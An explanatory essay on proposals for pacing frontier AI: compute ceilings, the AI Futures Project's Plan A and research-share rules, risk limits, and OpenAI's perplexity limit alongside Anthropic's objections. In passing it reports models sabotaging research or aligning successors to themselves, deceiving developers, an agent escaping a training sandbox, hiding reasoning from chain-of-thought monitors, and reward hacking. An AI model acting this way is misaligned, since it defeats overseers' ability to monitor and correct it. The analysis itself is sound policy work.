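The rule ended too early to provide much evidence on whether allotments can work in practice, but it does show how easily a new government can abandon them. The bureau issued the rule without a vote in Congress, so the next administration could drop it the same way. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is harder to change and has outlasted the rule, even though hardly anyone seems to think the number is still right.

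### Schedules and discretion

Europe's experience is discouraging for anyone who wants officials to lower a ceiling as algorithms improve. Nearly two years after France's request, the Commission hasn't changed the threshold, although it has the power to do so on its own. If a ceiling that was supposed to fall had stayed fixed for that long, effective compute under it could have grown about 8-fold with threefold yearly gains in efficiency, or 28-fold with sixfold gains. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the Commission can designate individual models below the threshold and so has less reason to hurry.

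If officials have to approve each increase under a growth cap and don't, the cap becomes a fixed ceiling. Companies would then have good reason to demand a decision, whereas under a falling ceiling they would benefit from each month of delay. An automatic schedule is therefore more important for a falling ceiling. With either kind of limit, a schedule would help developers plan, which matters because a large training run often takes several months and the company has to order the chips well before it starts.

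An automatic schedule may lower the ceiling at the wrong rate. If a law divides the ceiling by 3 every year but efficiency grows sixfold, the effective compute allowed doubles every year and is 32 times higher after five years. If the law divides by 6 and efficiency only triples, the effective compute allowed falls to a thirty-second of its original level over the same period. Officials who can revise the ceiling could correct either mistake, as long as they can measure efficiency. Erben and colleagues note that experiments at the frontier are prohibitively expensive, and suggest that regulators might need dedicated funding to test which improvements matter.

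A law could combine a scheduled decline with regulatory discretion. The ceiling might fall to a third of its level every year by default, but a regulator that published its evidence could choose any fraction between a half and a sixth. If the regulator missed the deadline, the default would apply. The legislature could still repeal the whole limit, but a regulator under pressure from companies couldn't stop the decline just by delaying a decision. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the ceiling stays where it is by default.

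A growth cap based only on the number of operations requires much less judgment. A government could publish the limit for every year to 2050, as Nardo did, and officials would mainly have to check that developers were counting their operations correctly.

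## The AI Futures Project's plans for slower progress

In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project published two plans that would slow AI without setting any ceiling in FLOP. The project is a forecasting group whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July, is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow down. It recommends this course but doesn't predict it. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, lists measures that the United States could take alone.

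### A ceiling that two governments raise together

Kokotajlo explained the four principles of Plan A in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. First, he said, governments should buy time by banning runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems at an ever faster rate. AI would then advance at roughly the pace of the past two decades. Second, companies should publish how they train their models. Third, several companies in several countries should have AI at about the same level, so that nobody has a monopoly. Fourth, progress should be reversible, so if the deal broke down, the countries would destroy the chips added since it was made.

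Plan A sets the pace of AI progress by limiting capability. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the limit in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* as a moving ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount, trying to go as fast as they can without compromising on safety. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising, at about the level of the best human experts. Companies may still make more copies of models at that level, and huge numbers of them work on alignment until about 2040. If they haven't solved it by then, the halt can continue. Plan A therefore works like a growth cap on capability until the mid-2030s and like a conditional limit afterwards.

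The two governments would have to agree on what is safe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for giving them no procedure to settle disagreements before they start threatening each other's data centres. *Total research transparency would be nice* treats openness as the main way that countries decide on the rules, because each can see the others' research and object to it. Both governments would then have plenty of evidence, but they could still interpret it differently. If both must approve any increase in the ceiling, a dispute about the next increase only causes delay. A dispute about something a company is already doing is more dangerous, because one side has to make the company stop.

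The amount of compute in the world would keep growing under the deal. The two governments would control the supply of new chips and trace the old ones, and the project thinks they could find 98.5% of the old ones. The chips would be housed in licensed data centres, some of which would only run finished models for customers, whose data would stay private. Kokotajlo said in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* that slow connections between the chips would make such a centre extremely inefficient for training. Companies would train new models in separate data centres, with inspectors from several countries on site, and publish logs of all the activity there.

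In the story, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. Governments eventually worry that such fast growth is destabilising and use tradable permits for compute and robots to hold it to about one doubling a year. If compute also doubled each year, it would grow by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, compared with Nardo's target of 0.2. But Nardo wanted to hold back the models themselves. Plan A uses the capability ceiling for that and the permits to hold back the economy.

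Alexander says going much slower than this would have its own dangers. The deal could collapse, as several nuclear agreements have. A government could secretly use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found to train a dangerous model, though the project thinks this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms could also make dangerous training possible on a university's hardware.

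A reply under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently from Kokotajlo's team, gives about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades before 2040, and about a 10% chance that a covert project reaches top-expert level undetected by then. On those odds, the ten-year delay is closer to a good outcome than to an average one. The team also gives only a 5–20% chance that governments adopt something like Plan A.

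### Restricting chips instead of algorithms

Plan A deliberately slows algorithmic progress so that most improvement comes from using more compute. This serves the plan's aim of keeping progress reversible, because governments can destroy chips but cannot erase knowledge of a training method.

Slowing algorithmic progress is difficult, though. Openness should help a little, because a company gains less from a discovery that it has to share. But publishing also attracts researchers, who like getting credit for their work. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's authors found this point compelling and conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

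Another commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. In the commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that makes its models a bit smarter in a way the usual benchmarks don't detect. The paper gives too little detail for others to reconstruct the work fully. The American regulator asks its Indian counterpart about it, but nobody wants a diplomatic fight over an improvement that seems so small, and European and American companies have probably copied the idea by the time the regulators resolve anything.

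Under Plan A*, a variant from the same discussion, governments would instead heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance. The commenter who described it thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own, and someone who replied ranked it among about five plans competitive with the published one.

Whether it would hold off superintelligence that long depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. Suppose governments had frozen training compute in mid-2026, and superintelligence requires the effective compute that unrestricted growth would reach three and a half years later. If training compute would have grown fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the target is 13,000 times the starting level. If efficiency kept growing at that rate during the freeze, better algorithms alone would reach the target in 8.6 years. With sixfold growth in efficiency,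 the target is higher, but better algorithms would reach it in 6.6 years. To hold off superintelligence for 15 years, the freeze would have to cut the yearly gain in efficiency to about a factor of 2, and for 30 years, to about 1.4.

Fifteen years seems possible on these figures because, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out, past efficiency gains would have looked much smaller if compute had not grown. Thirty years looks optimistic, especially if AI systems take over much of the research.

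Governments can probably control chips more competently than ideas, but scarcity makes hidden chips more valuable. In reply to a stricter proposal to dismantle the chip industry altogether, one participant pointed out that a secret cluster of 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage in Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but might give it a significant advantage in a world without new chips.

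### Measures the United States could take alone

Nothing important happens in Plan A until the deal with China, which Kokotajlo told Lawfare may have been a mistake. He now thinks China is more likely to join if the United States has already begun to regulate its own companies. The August proposals start from that idea. They followed a July letter in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for the tools to "pace" AI, meaning to deliberately choose how fast it advances.

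The simplest measure is a temporary pause. A government could require each company to use all of its compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap. Companies might generate training data and save it for later, and their engineers could still learn to run existing models more efficiently.

A gentler rule might require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for improving its models, including training, experiments and any AI systems that work as researchers. The company would also have to promise not to train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise, a friendly customer could use the 70% to generate training data and sell it back.

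Publication is meant to spare regulators the very hard task of telling safety research from capabilities research. If a company did capabilities research with the safety share, it would pay for all the compute and its competitors would get the results for free. But too much openness could make the safety work less useful, because a company won't run experiments on its best models if that reveals how it built them. The project would therefore start at 5%, let auditors approve some redactions, and go to 25% only if this produced safety research without too much capabilities progress.

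Another proposal would restrict which models a company may use for AI research, without limiting compute. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier would qualify. The public could then use a new model for months before the company used it to help build its successor. The rule would also delay any attempt by a misaligned model to sabotage research or align the next model to itself. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a different kind of delay, with waiting periods between generations of models.

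Readers of the AI Futures Project's post found two problems with this rule. Companies might keep making their models more capable during the nine months without the real-world feedback that reveals alignment failures. It is also hard to determine when training ends, since developers often update a finished model. A company would have a reason to put off safety fixes if every update restarted the nine months, but it could keep adding new abilities to an old model if updates didn't count. A regulator would need to limit the size of updates, and that limit could well become another compute threshold.

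### One cut, then growth as before

The share rule caps research at a percentage of a company's compute, so the research compute it allows grows as fast as the company's total compute. If a company that uses 60% of its compute to improve its models has to reduce this to 5%, its research compute falls by a factor of 12. If its total compute grows 4.5-fold a year, research compute returns to its old level after 1.7 years and keeps growing at that rate.

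The table compares this with a true growth cap, which lets research compute rise by 58% a year. Research compute is set to 1 before either rule takes effect.

| Years after the rule starts | No rule | 5% share | Growth cap of 58% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 91 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1,845 | 154 | 10 |

The share rule is stricter than the growth cap for about 2.4 years, but after five years it allows fifteen times as much research compute.

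The 1.7 years is also roughly the longest delay the share rule can cause, if the company's total compute keeps growing at the same rate. After 1.7 years, the company has as much research compute as on the day the rule began, and better algorithms, so it should progress at least as fast as it would have from the start without the rule. The delay is shorter if the safety research is also useful for capabilities. The project assumes that this spillover is worth another 5% of the company's compute, which makes the cut sixfold and the delay at most 1.2 years. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about a looser split, with 80% of compute for customers and 20% for research, which would be a threefold cut, or about nine months of growth.

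The rule might also slow the company's overall growth. To get one more chip for its own research, a company at the limit would have to buy twenty and find customers for fourteen of them. If customer demand grew more slowly than 4.5-fold a year, research would too. But if demand was strong, the rule would push companies into selling more of their compute, and they could spend the revenue on chips.

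Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes people, grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. In such a model, a one-time cut in compute sets progress back once, while a cap on compute growth of 58% a year would slow progress by about 70% for as long as it lasted. This is because 58% a year is 0.2 OOMs, about 30% of the uncapped 0.65. However, their model rules out runaway progress from better software alone, which is what the AI Futures Project fears most.

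A regulator could turn the share rule into a growth cap by lowering the share every year. To hold research compute to 58% growth a year while total compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the share would have to fall from 5% to 1.8% after one year, 0.6% after two and 0.2% after three. The project wants governments to adjust the shares as they measure how fast capabilities are rising. But auditors would struggle to check a share of 0.2%, because a small error in classifying the other 99.8% could double the compute available for research.

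### When in AI development a delay is most useful

The AI Futures Project ran the share rule and the nine-month rule through its own model of AI progress, using the median assumptions of Kokotajlo and those of his colleague Eli Lifland as two baselines. The share rule took effect at a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Most of the extra time under the share rule came at relatively low levels of capability. Progress under the nine-month rule was faster than under the share rule at low levels and slower at high ones.

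An invented example, much simpler than the project's model, shows why. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and research speed is also proportional to research compute. With the compute available at the start, the first generation would take six months. Total compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and the model doing the research at the start is already nine months old.

| Rule | Time for the first generation | Time for the fifth generation | Time for all five |
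|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months | 5 days | 7 months |
| Research compute grows 58% a year | 5.4 months | 8 days | 10 months |
| Research share cut from 60% to 5% | 18 months | 8 days | 23 months |
| Only models at least nine months old | 4.5 months | 42 days | 12 months |

The share rule adds 16 months, but 14 of them come before the company has finished the first generation. By the fifth generation, the company's total compute has grown so much that the rule hardly matters. The nine-month rule adds only five months, all after the first generation, because every new model has to wait before it can speed up the research. The growth cap adds the least because its effect compounds over several years, and here the five generations take less than one year.

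These numbers exaggerate the effect of compute if people still do much of the research. Kokotajlo guesses that a tenfold cut in compute would slow research about threefold, so a twelvefold cut would slow it a little more than that. If he is right, the share rule would cause a shorter delay than the example suggests. The effect of the nine-month rule also depends on how much AI contributes to research. If AI speeds up research only slightly, making companies use older models holds them back only a little, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have less reason to oppose the rule.

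The project cares most about slowing down late, when AI systems are close to superintelligence. Mistakes are more dangerous then, and the systems are better at helping with alignment research and government. A month with top-expert AI could therefore be far more useful than a month with today's models. The project's main objection to its own share rule is that it adds most of its time at low capability levels, where time is less useful. But if companies can't protect their models, time at those levels has an advantage, because competitors have less to steal or imitate while the models are weaker.

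The argument also depends on companies being able to use the strong models safely during the extra months. If those models are already deceiving their developers, more time with them may be worth little, and stopping earlier would have been better. That worry is the reason for MIRI's low ceiling.

### Limiting the risk itself

A limit on risk could, in principle, put the delay where it is most useful. The AI Futures Project prefers this system if a government can run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep it below a maximum, such as 1% a month. A company that could show its work was safe could continue at full speed.

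The companies would then have a reason to do more than slow down. If one of them caught its model trying to align the next model to itself, slowing down might help, but withdrawing the model until the problem was fixed would be better. A company might also choose a safer algorithm that is ten times less efficient, or pay for more monitoring, because either would lower its assessed risk, whereas the share rule gives it no reason to do either.

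The 1% limit comes from an example in which moving from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75% chance of a takeover. Regulation reduces this risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing the 40% among three companies gives roughly 1% a month each. The project says the limit would have to be above this average in the later months, because the early months are probably less risky. It also admits that 1% is enormous. The American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

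But under a monthly limit, the total risk still grows over time. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of a takeover is 42% after a year and a half, 60% after two and a half years and 97% after ten. A government that used the rule to gain time would therefore need a lower monthly limit for a longer delay. To keep the total at 40% over ten years, as long as the delay in Plan A, the limit for each company would have to be about 0.14% a month.

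Nobody yet knows how to measure such a risk. METR has published a risk report on frontier companies, but it contains no numerical estimates. If assessors put a company's risk at 1% when it was really 3%, the chance of a takeover over eighteen months would be 81% rather than 42%, and there would be no safe way to discover the mistake. Companies would also press the assessors for lower estimates, while a government could press for higher ones to punish a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove. A share rule is cruder but applies equally to everyone, and an auditor can more easily show that a company broke it.

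The assessments would also miss some dangers. A company could keep its own risk low this month while neglecting alignment research that will matter in two years, or while building a model that a less careful competitor might steal.

The rule also depends on auditors having access. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post noted that METR has employee-level access at Anthropic only because the company allows it, and that the company could withdraw it if an audit threatened to interfere with training. Another reader compared this with banking, where the law gives examiners a right of entry. A similar legal right seems necessary for the share rule and the nine-month rule too, since auditors would have to see how a company uses its compute and its models.

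### How long the United States could slow down alone

The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms. The United States could therefore gain at most a year or so by slowing down on its own, unless China chose to slow down as well. An international agreement could gain years or even decades.

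This limit makes the timing argument more important. In the example with five generations, the share rule added 16 months, nearly all of them at the start. A government might use up its whole lead that way and then have to lift the rule just as the models became dangerous. The nine-month rule would use less of the lead and save it for later.

Some readers objected that any slowdown would let China take the lead in AI. The project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close. It also argues that racing may not protect the American lead, because American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models. If they slowed down while improving their security, they might end up further ahead. Both replies are reasonable, but the first depends on American officials knowing how close China is, which would be difficult if China ran a secret project.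 Companies that had spent a year with little research compute might also need time to return to full speed.

### When to begin

The project's members agree that strong measures should be in force by the Automated Coder milestone. Their median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin aggressive measures now. Some think starting now would clearly help, and others think it would be neutral or slightly good.

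Starting early would mostly delay Automated Coder and lengthen the dangerous period after it by less. This effect could be strong with the share rule. If a company had been under the rule for several years before it reached the milestone, its research compute would have recovered long before then, and its rapid progress afterwards would be nearly as fast as without the rule. An early start could also use up some of the lead over China. But a government that plans to wait for Automated Coder may change its mind, or recognise the milestone only after companies have passed it. Starting early would also set a precedent and give officials practice. All the members support trying moderate measures now, in particular a minimum share of 5–20% for safety research.

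The project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation. A reader of the project's post disagreed. No existing law mentions shares of compute or limits on AI research, and courts might not let a president impose such limits under emergency powers. The reader estimated that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after September 11, 2001. Even to pass an emergency law, Congress would need a text to vote on, and officials would need to know how to check what a company is using its compute for.

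## OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how well a model may predict text, rather than how much compute a company may use to train it. They would measure this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. Developers would promise not to train a model with a perplexity below an agreed number until they had better ways to monitor AI systems.

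### How a model gets its score

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, a tester runs it on text it hasn't seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. The negative logarithm of this probability is zero when the probability is 1 and rises as the probability falls. The average over all the tokens is the log-perplexity, the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws.

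Suppose a test document continues with the three tokens "the", "cat" and "slept".

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| cat | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| slept | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The numbers in the last column add up to 4.38, so the log-perplexity is 4.38 / 3, or 1.46. The perplexity is e^1.46, about 4.3. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

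### A limit that offsets better algorithms

More compute lowers log-perplexity, and so do better training methods and data. Scaling laws often have the following shape, although the numbers here are invented:

log-perplexity = 0.5 + 0.26 × (E / 10^26)^(−0.1)

E is again effective compute, C × A. The 0.5 is the lowest log-perplexity any model can reach, because text is never fully predictable. At 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, the log-perplexity is 0.76.

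On this curve, a model reaches 0.70 when its effective compute is 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. A limit of 0.70 therefore allows a training run of at most 1.4 × 10^27 / A FLOP, and this maximum shrinks as methods improve.

| Years after the limit starts | Largest run allowed if efficiency triples each year | Largest run allowed if efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
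| 1 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3 | 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5 | 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

This is a falling ceiling on compute, but nobody has to estimate how fast it should fall, which is an advantage because estimates of that rate vary widely. The limit would still be hard to enforce. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, then after five years a developer could break the limit with less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

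Small differences in the score also correspond to large differences in effective compute. On the same invented curve, lowering the limit from 0.70 to 0.68 would allow 2.9 times as much.

A model's perplexity is harder to calculate before training than its training compute. But Kaplan notes that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, and a developer can measure it during pretraining and stop before crossing the limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists this early measurement among Pachocki's reasons for choosing perplexity. Pachocki also thinks perplexity can summarise broad ability in one number, levels off more slowly than benchmark scores, and can indicate new abilities before anyone has tested for them.

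### Pachocki's scores and conditions

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although they help competitors gauge the company's progress. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

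Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

OpenAI may reach that range soon. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, scored about the same as GPT-4, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. If OpenAI's scores kept falling at that year's average pace, the company would reach 0.70 early in 2027. This projection is rough because progress in pretraining is uneven, but if it is right, companies would have little time to negotiate a limit at 0.70.

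Pachocki's common limits would be "based on perplexity and other measurements". He suggests that developers could go beyond the first limit after reaching a milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

Some evidence links perplexity to monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues, including Pachocki, found that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. The researchers call this an imperfect measure of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models improve.

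The first limit would stay in place until researchers reached the milestone, however long that took. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to fund the research, since success would let them train stronger models. Pachocki hopes the first limit will lead to a series of limits, each with its own condition.

Much therefore depends on the test for success. The companies waiting to train stronger models would also know the most about the new monitor, so they would need an outside judge. Even a test run honestly might mislead them, because they could try the monitor only on models above the limit before relying on it for a model below. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, doubts that researchers will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

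### Altman and Brockman's version

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman said in a separate statement that the limits could rise as human capabilities grow and as confidence in safety measures increases (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

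In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested limiting the yearly growth of AI capability but did not name a unit of measurement. Altman and Brockman now have a possible unit, and they have replaced the yearly rate with a condition.

The part about human capabilities is harder to apply. A perplexity score doesn't show how a model compares with people, so developers would need another test to decide when people had become capable enough to justify raising the limit. They would also have to decide whether to count what people can do with AI tools, since improvements in AI could then justify a higher limit.

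Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman don't give a number for that threshold, say who would check compliance or describe a penalty. Pachocki didn't give a number or a start date either, and three OpenAI employees soon said that the company hadn't made a specific proposal.

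These gaps matter because OpenAI argues that careful companies fall behind without common rules. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Under an agreement with no penalty, a company that kept its promise could still lose customers to one that didn't. The education technology commentator Stephen Downes (2026) called the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

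The description may fit the November 30 post, since a limit without a number doesn't restrict anyone. It fits the idea of a conditional limit less well, because a company could choose a number and a milestone now, and an outside evaluator could check them.

### Tokens and test data

Developers split text into tokens in different ways, which changes the average. Suppose a second model uses two tokens for "slept" but assigns the same probability to the whole phrase "the cat slept". The total is still 4.38, but dividing it by four tokens gives a log-perplexity of 1.10 instead of 1.46, even though the second model predicts the text no better.

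Manheim warned that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit on perplexity per token would make them look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct. Manheim had already noted that the words "other measurements" would allow a correction, but thought that a good-faith proposal wouldn't leave rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. The problem may also affect OpenAI's own series of scores, because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4.

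Scoring by byte would solve this. A byte stores one English letter or space, so "the cat slept" is 13 bytes long. Dividing 4.38 by 13 gives 0.34 for both models, however they split the text.

A model's score also depends on the test text. OpenAI measured its models on code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that newer models may score better partly because developers now train them on more code. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 0.237 on Anthropic's measure and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761 on OpenAI's, but Anthropic uses its own data and units, so the two scores don't show which model predicts text better.

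A common test set would make the scores comparable, and researchers have already tried something similar with models that anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested models on web text, code and a mixture of other data, all from after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in tokens. The three kinds of text gave similar results, which suggests that OpenAI's reliance on code may not distort its scores much.

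The organisation running the test would have to keep the text secret and replace it regularly. If a developer accidentally trained on some of it, the model's score would fall and the developer might seem to have crossed the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could create a shared test set fairly easily. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, they support the limit but consider it less useful than some other ways of slowing AI.

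Per-byte scoring and a common test set would deal with the objections about comparing companies. The score would still leave out reasoning and later training, and these changes would do little about the incentives that a limit creates.

### Abilities gained after pretraining

Kaplan published Anthropic's reply on December 4, along with the company's own loss scores. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

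OpenAI's own scores illustrate the problem. The table compares them with the results 机器之心 reports for Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, capability scores likewise rose from 130 to 140.5 while loss stayed at 0.279. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

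OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have stopped little besides GPT-4.5 in that time, even though OpenAI's models became much more capable. The same limit would have restricted OpenAI severely in 2026, when its pretraining improved quickly. How much a perplexity limit slows AI therefore depends on how much of the progress comes from pretraining.

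Ivanov tried to estimate the effect of a fixed perplexity limit from 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability from its release date and the perplexity of its pretrained base model. At the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under the limit (uncertainty range 35% to 75%).

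That is a sizeable slowdown, but unlike the companies in the data, companies under a limit would move researchers and compute from pretraining to the later stages, which could speed up progress there. Ivanov therefore treats the estimate as an upper bound on the slowdown. But returns from later training might diminish if the pretrained models stopped improving, which would make the limit more effective. He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' unpublished models.

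Larsen and colleagues think current pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. Such a system could probably help build still more capable AI without crossing the perplexity limit. If they are right, the limit would not prevent what many of its supporters fear most. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. His "other measurements" could cover them, but he hasn't proposed any in detail.

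### Making a model look worse

Developers normally want low perplexity, but under a limit, a company might prefer an equally useful model with higher perplexity. Kaplan's second objection is that such a model would be easy to make.

The simplest tricks exploit the logarithm. If a model gives a token a probability of zero and the token then appears, the log-perplexity is infinite. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, yet have infinite perplexity on any text containing it. Auditors would notice an infinite perplexity immediately, but they might miss a subtler version of the trick.

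Overconfidence can also give a more accurate model a worse (higher) perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more confident model gets the better score only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 99.9% nine times out of ten and 0.1% the tenth time. Its log-perplexity is 0.69. Another model gives the right token a probability of 90% eight times out of ten and 40% the other two times, when a wrong token gets a higher probability. Its log-perplexity is 0.27, which is better than the first model's even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

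Kaplan mentions methods that are more likely in practice. A developer could change how training slows down near the end, add a second training objective, or let the format of its data drift away from the format of the test. None of these necessarily makes the model less capable after reinforcement learning. On the invented scaling curve, a company that made its score 0.01 worse in this way could use 67% more effective compute under a limit of 0.70.

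Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so a worse score costs a company almost nothing. Lowering a score for the finished model's abilities would cost more, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Kaplan thinks an auditor would catch the lie more easily.

Auditors could respond by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. A secret test set would make it harder for a company to worsen its model's score on particular passages, but the company could still worsen the model's predictions in general. The hardest cases to judge would be those without clear intent to cheat. If a company switched to a method that predicts several tokens at once, its old and new scores might not be comparable, and auditors would have to decide whether the company had a good technical reason for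 the switch.

Manheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game than pretraining perplexity, as long as nobody deliberately worsens a model's score on the test data. That seems plausible for an agreement among companies that mostly trust each other. Without that trust, the agreement needs auditors with access to the whole training process, so the score is no longer a simple, inexpensive way to check compliance.

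### Heavier reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that a perplexity limit could make AI less safe. Companies would have reason to pretrain smaller models and use much more reinforcement learning, or to move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for good results. If an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy use of it can train the model to get a high score instead of doing what its developers wanted.

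As evidence that stronger pretraining can help, Kaplan compared four models that went through later training together. Their scores in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained model got larger and stronger. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

Four models from one company are too few to settle the question. Kaplan also says that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of the four that it might be in a test, which may explain its better behavior.

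Wang and colleagues' results support part of each company's argument. Lower perplexity helped models solve problems without written reasoning, as OpenAI fears. But reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could help them hide things from a monitor. A limit on perplexity alone would slow gains in unwritten reasoning but might speed up gains in control over written reasoning.

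Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models may do more hidden reasoning, but expects developers to use stronger models as monitors too. He considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater danger. There is too little evidence to show whether he is right, though it suggests that a perplexity limit should be paired with some restriction on later training.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

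Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add measurements of finished models. One would be a broad capability score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the basket of benchmarks a reader once suggested to Nardo. Evaluators would also test whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that research people still oversee. They would work inside the companies, with access similar to employees'. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to host such evaluators. The evaluators could also check perplexity, which would fill the gap in OpenAI's proposal.

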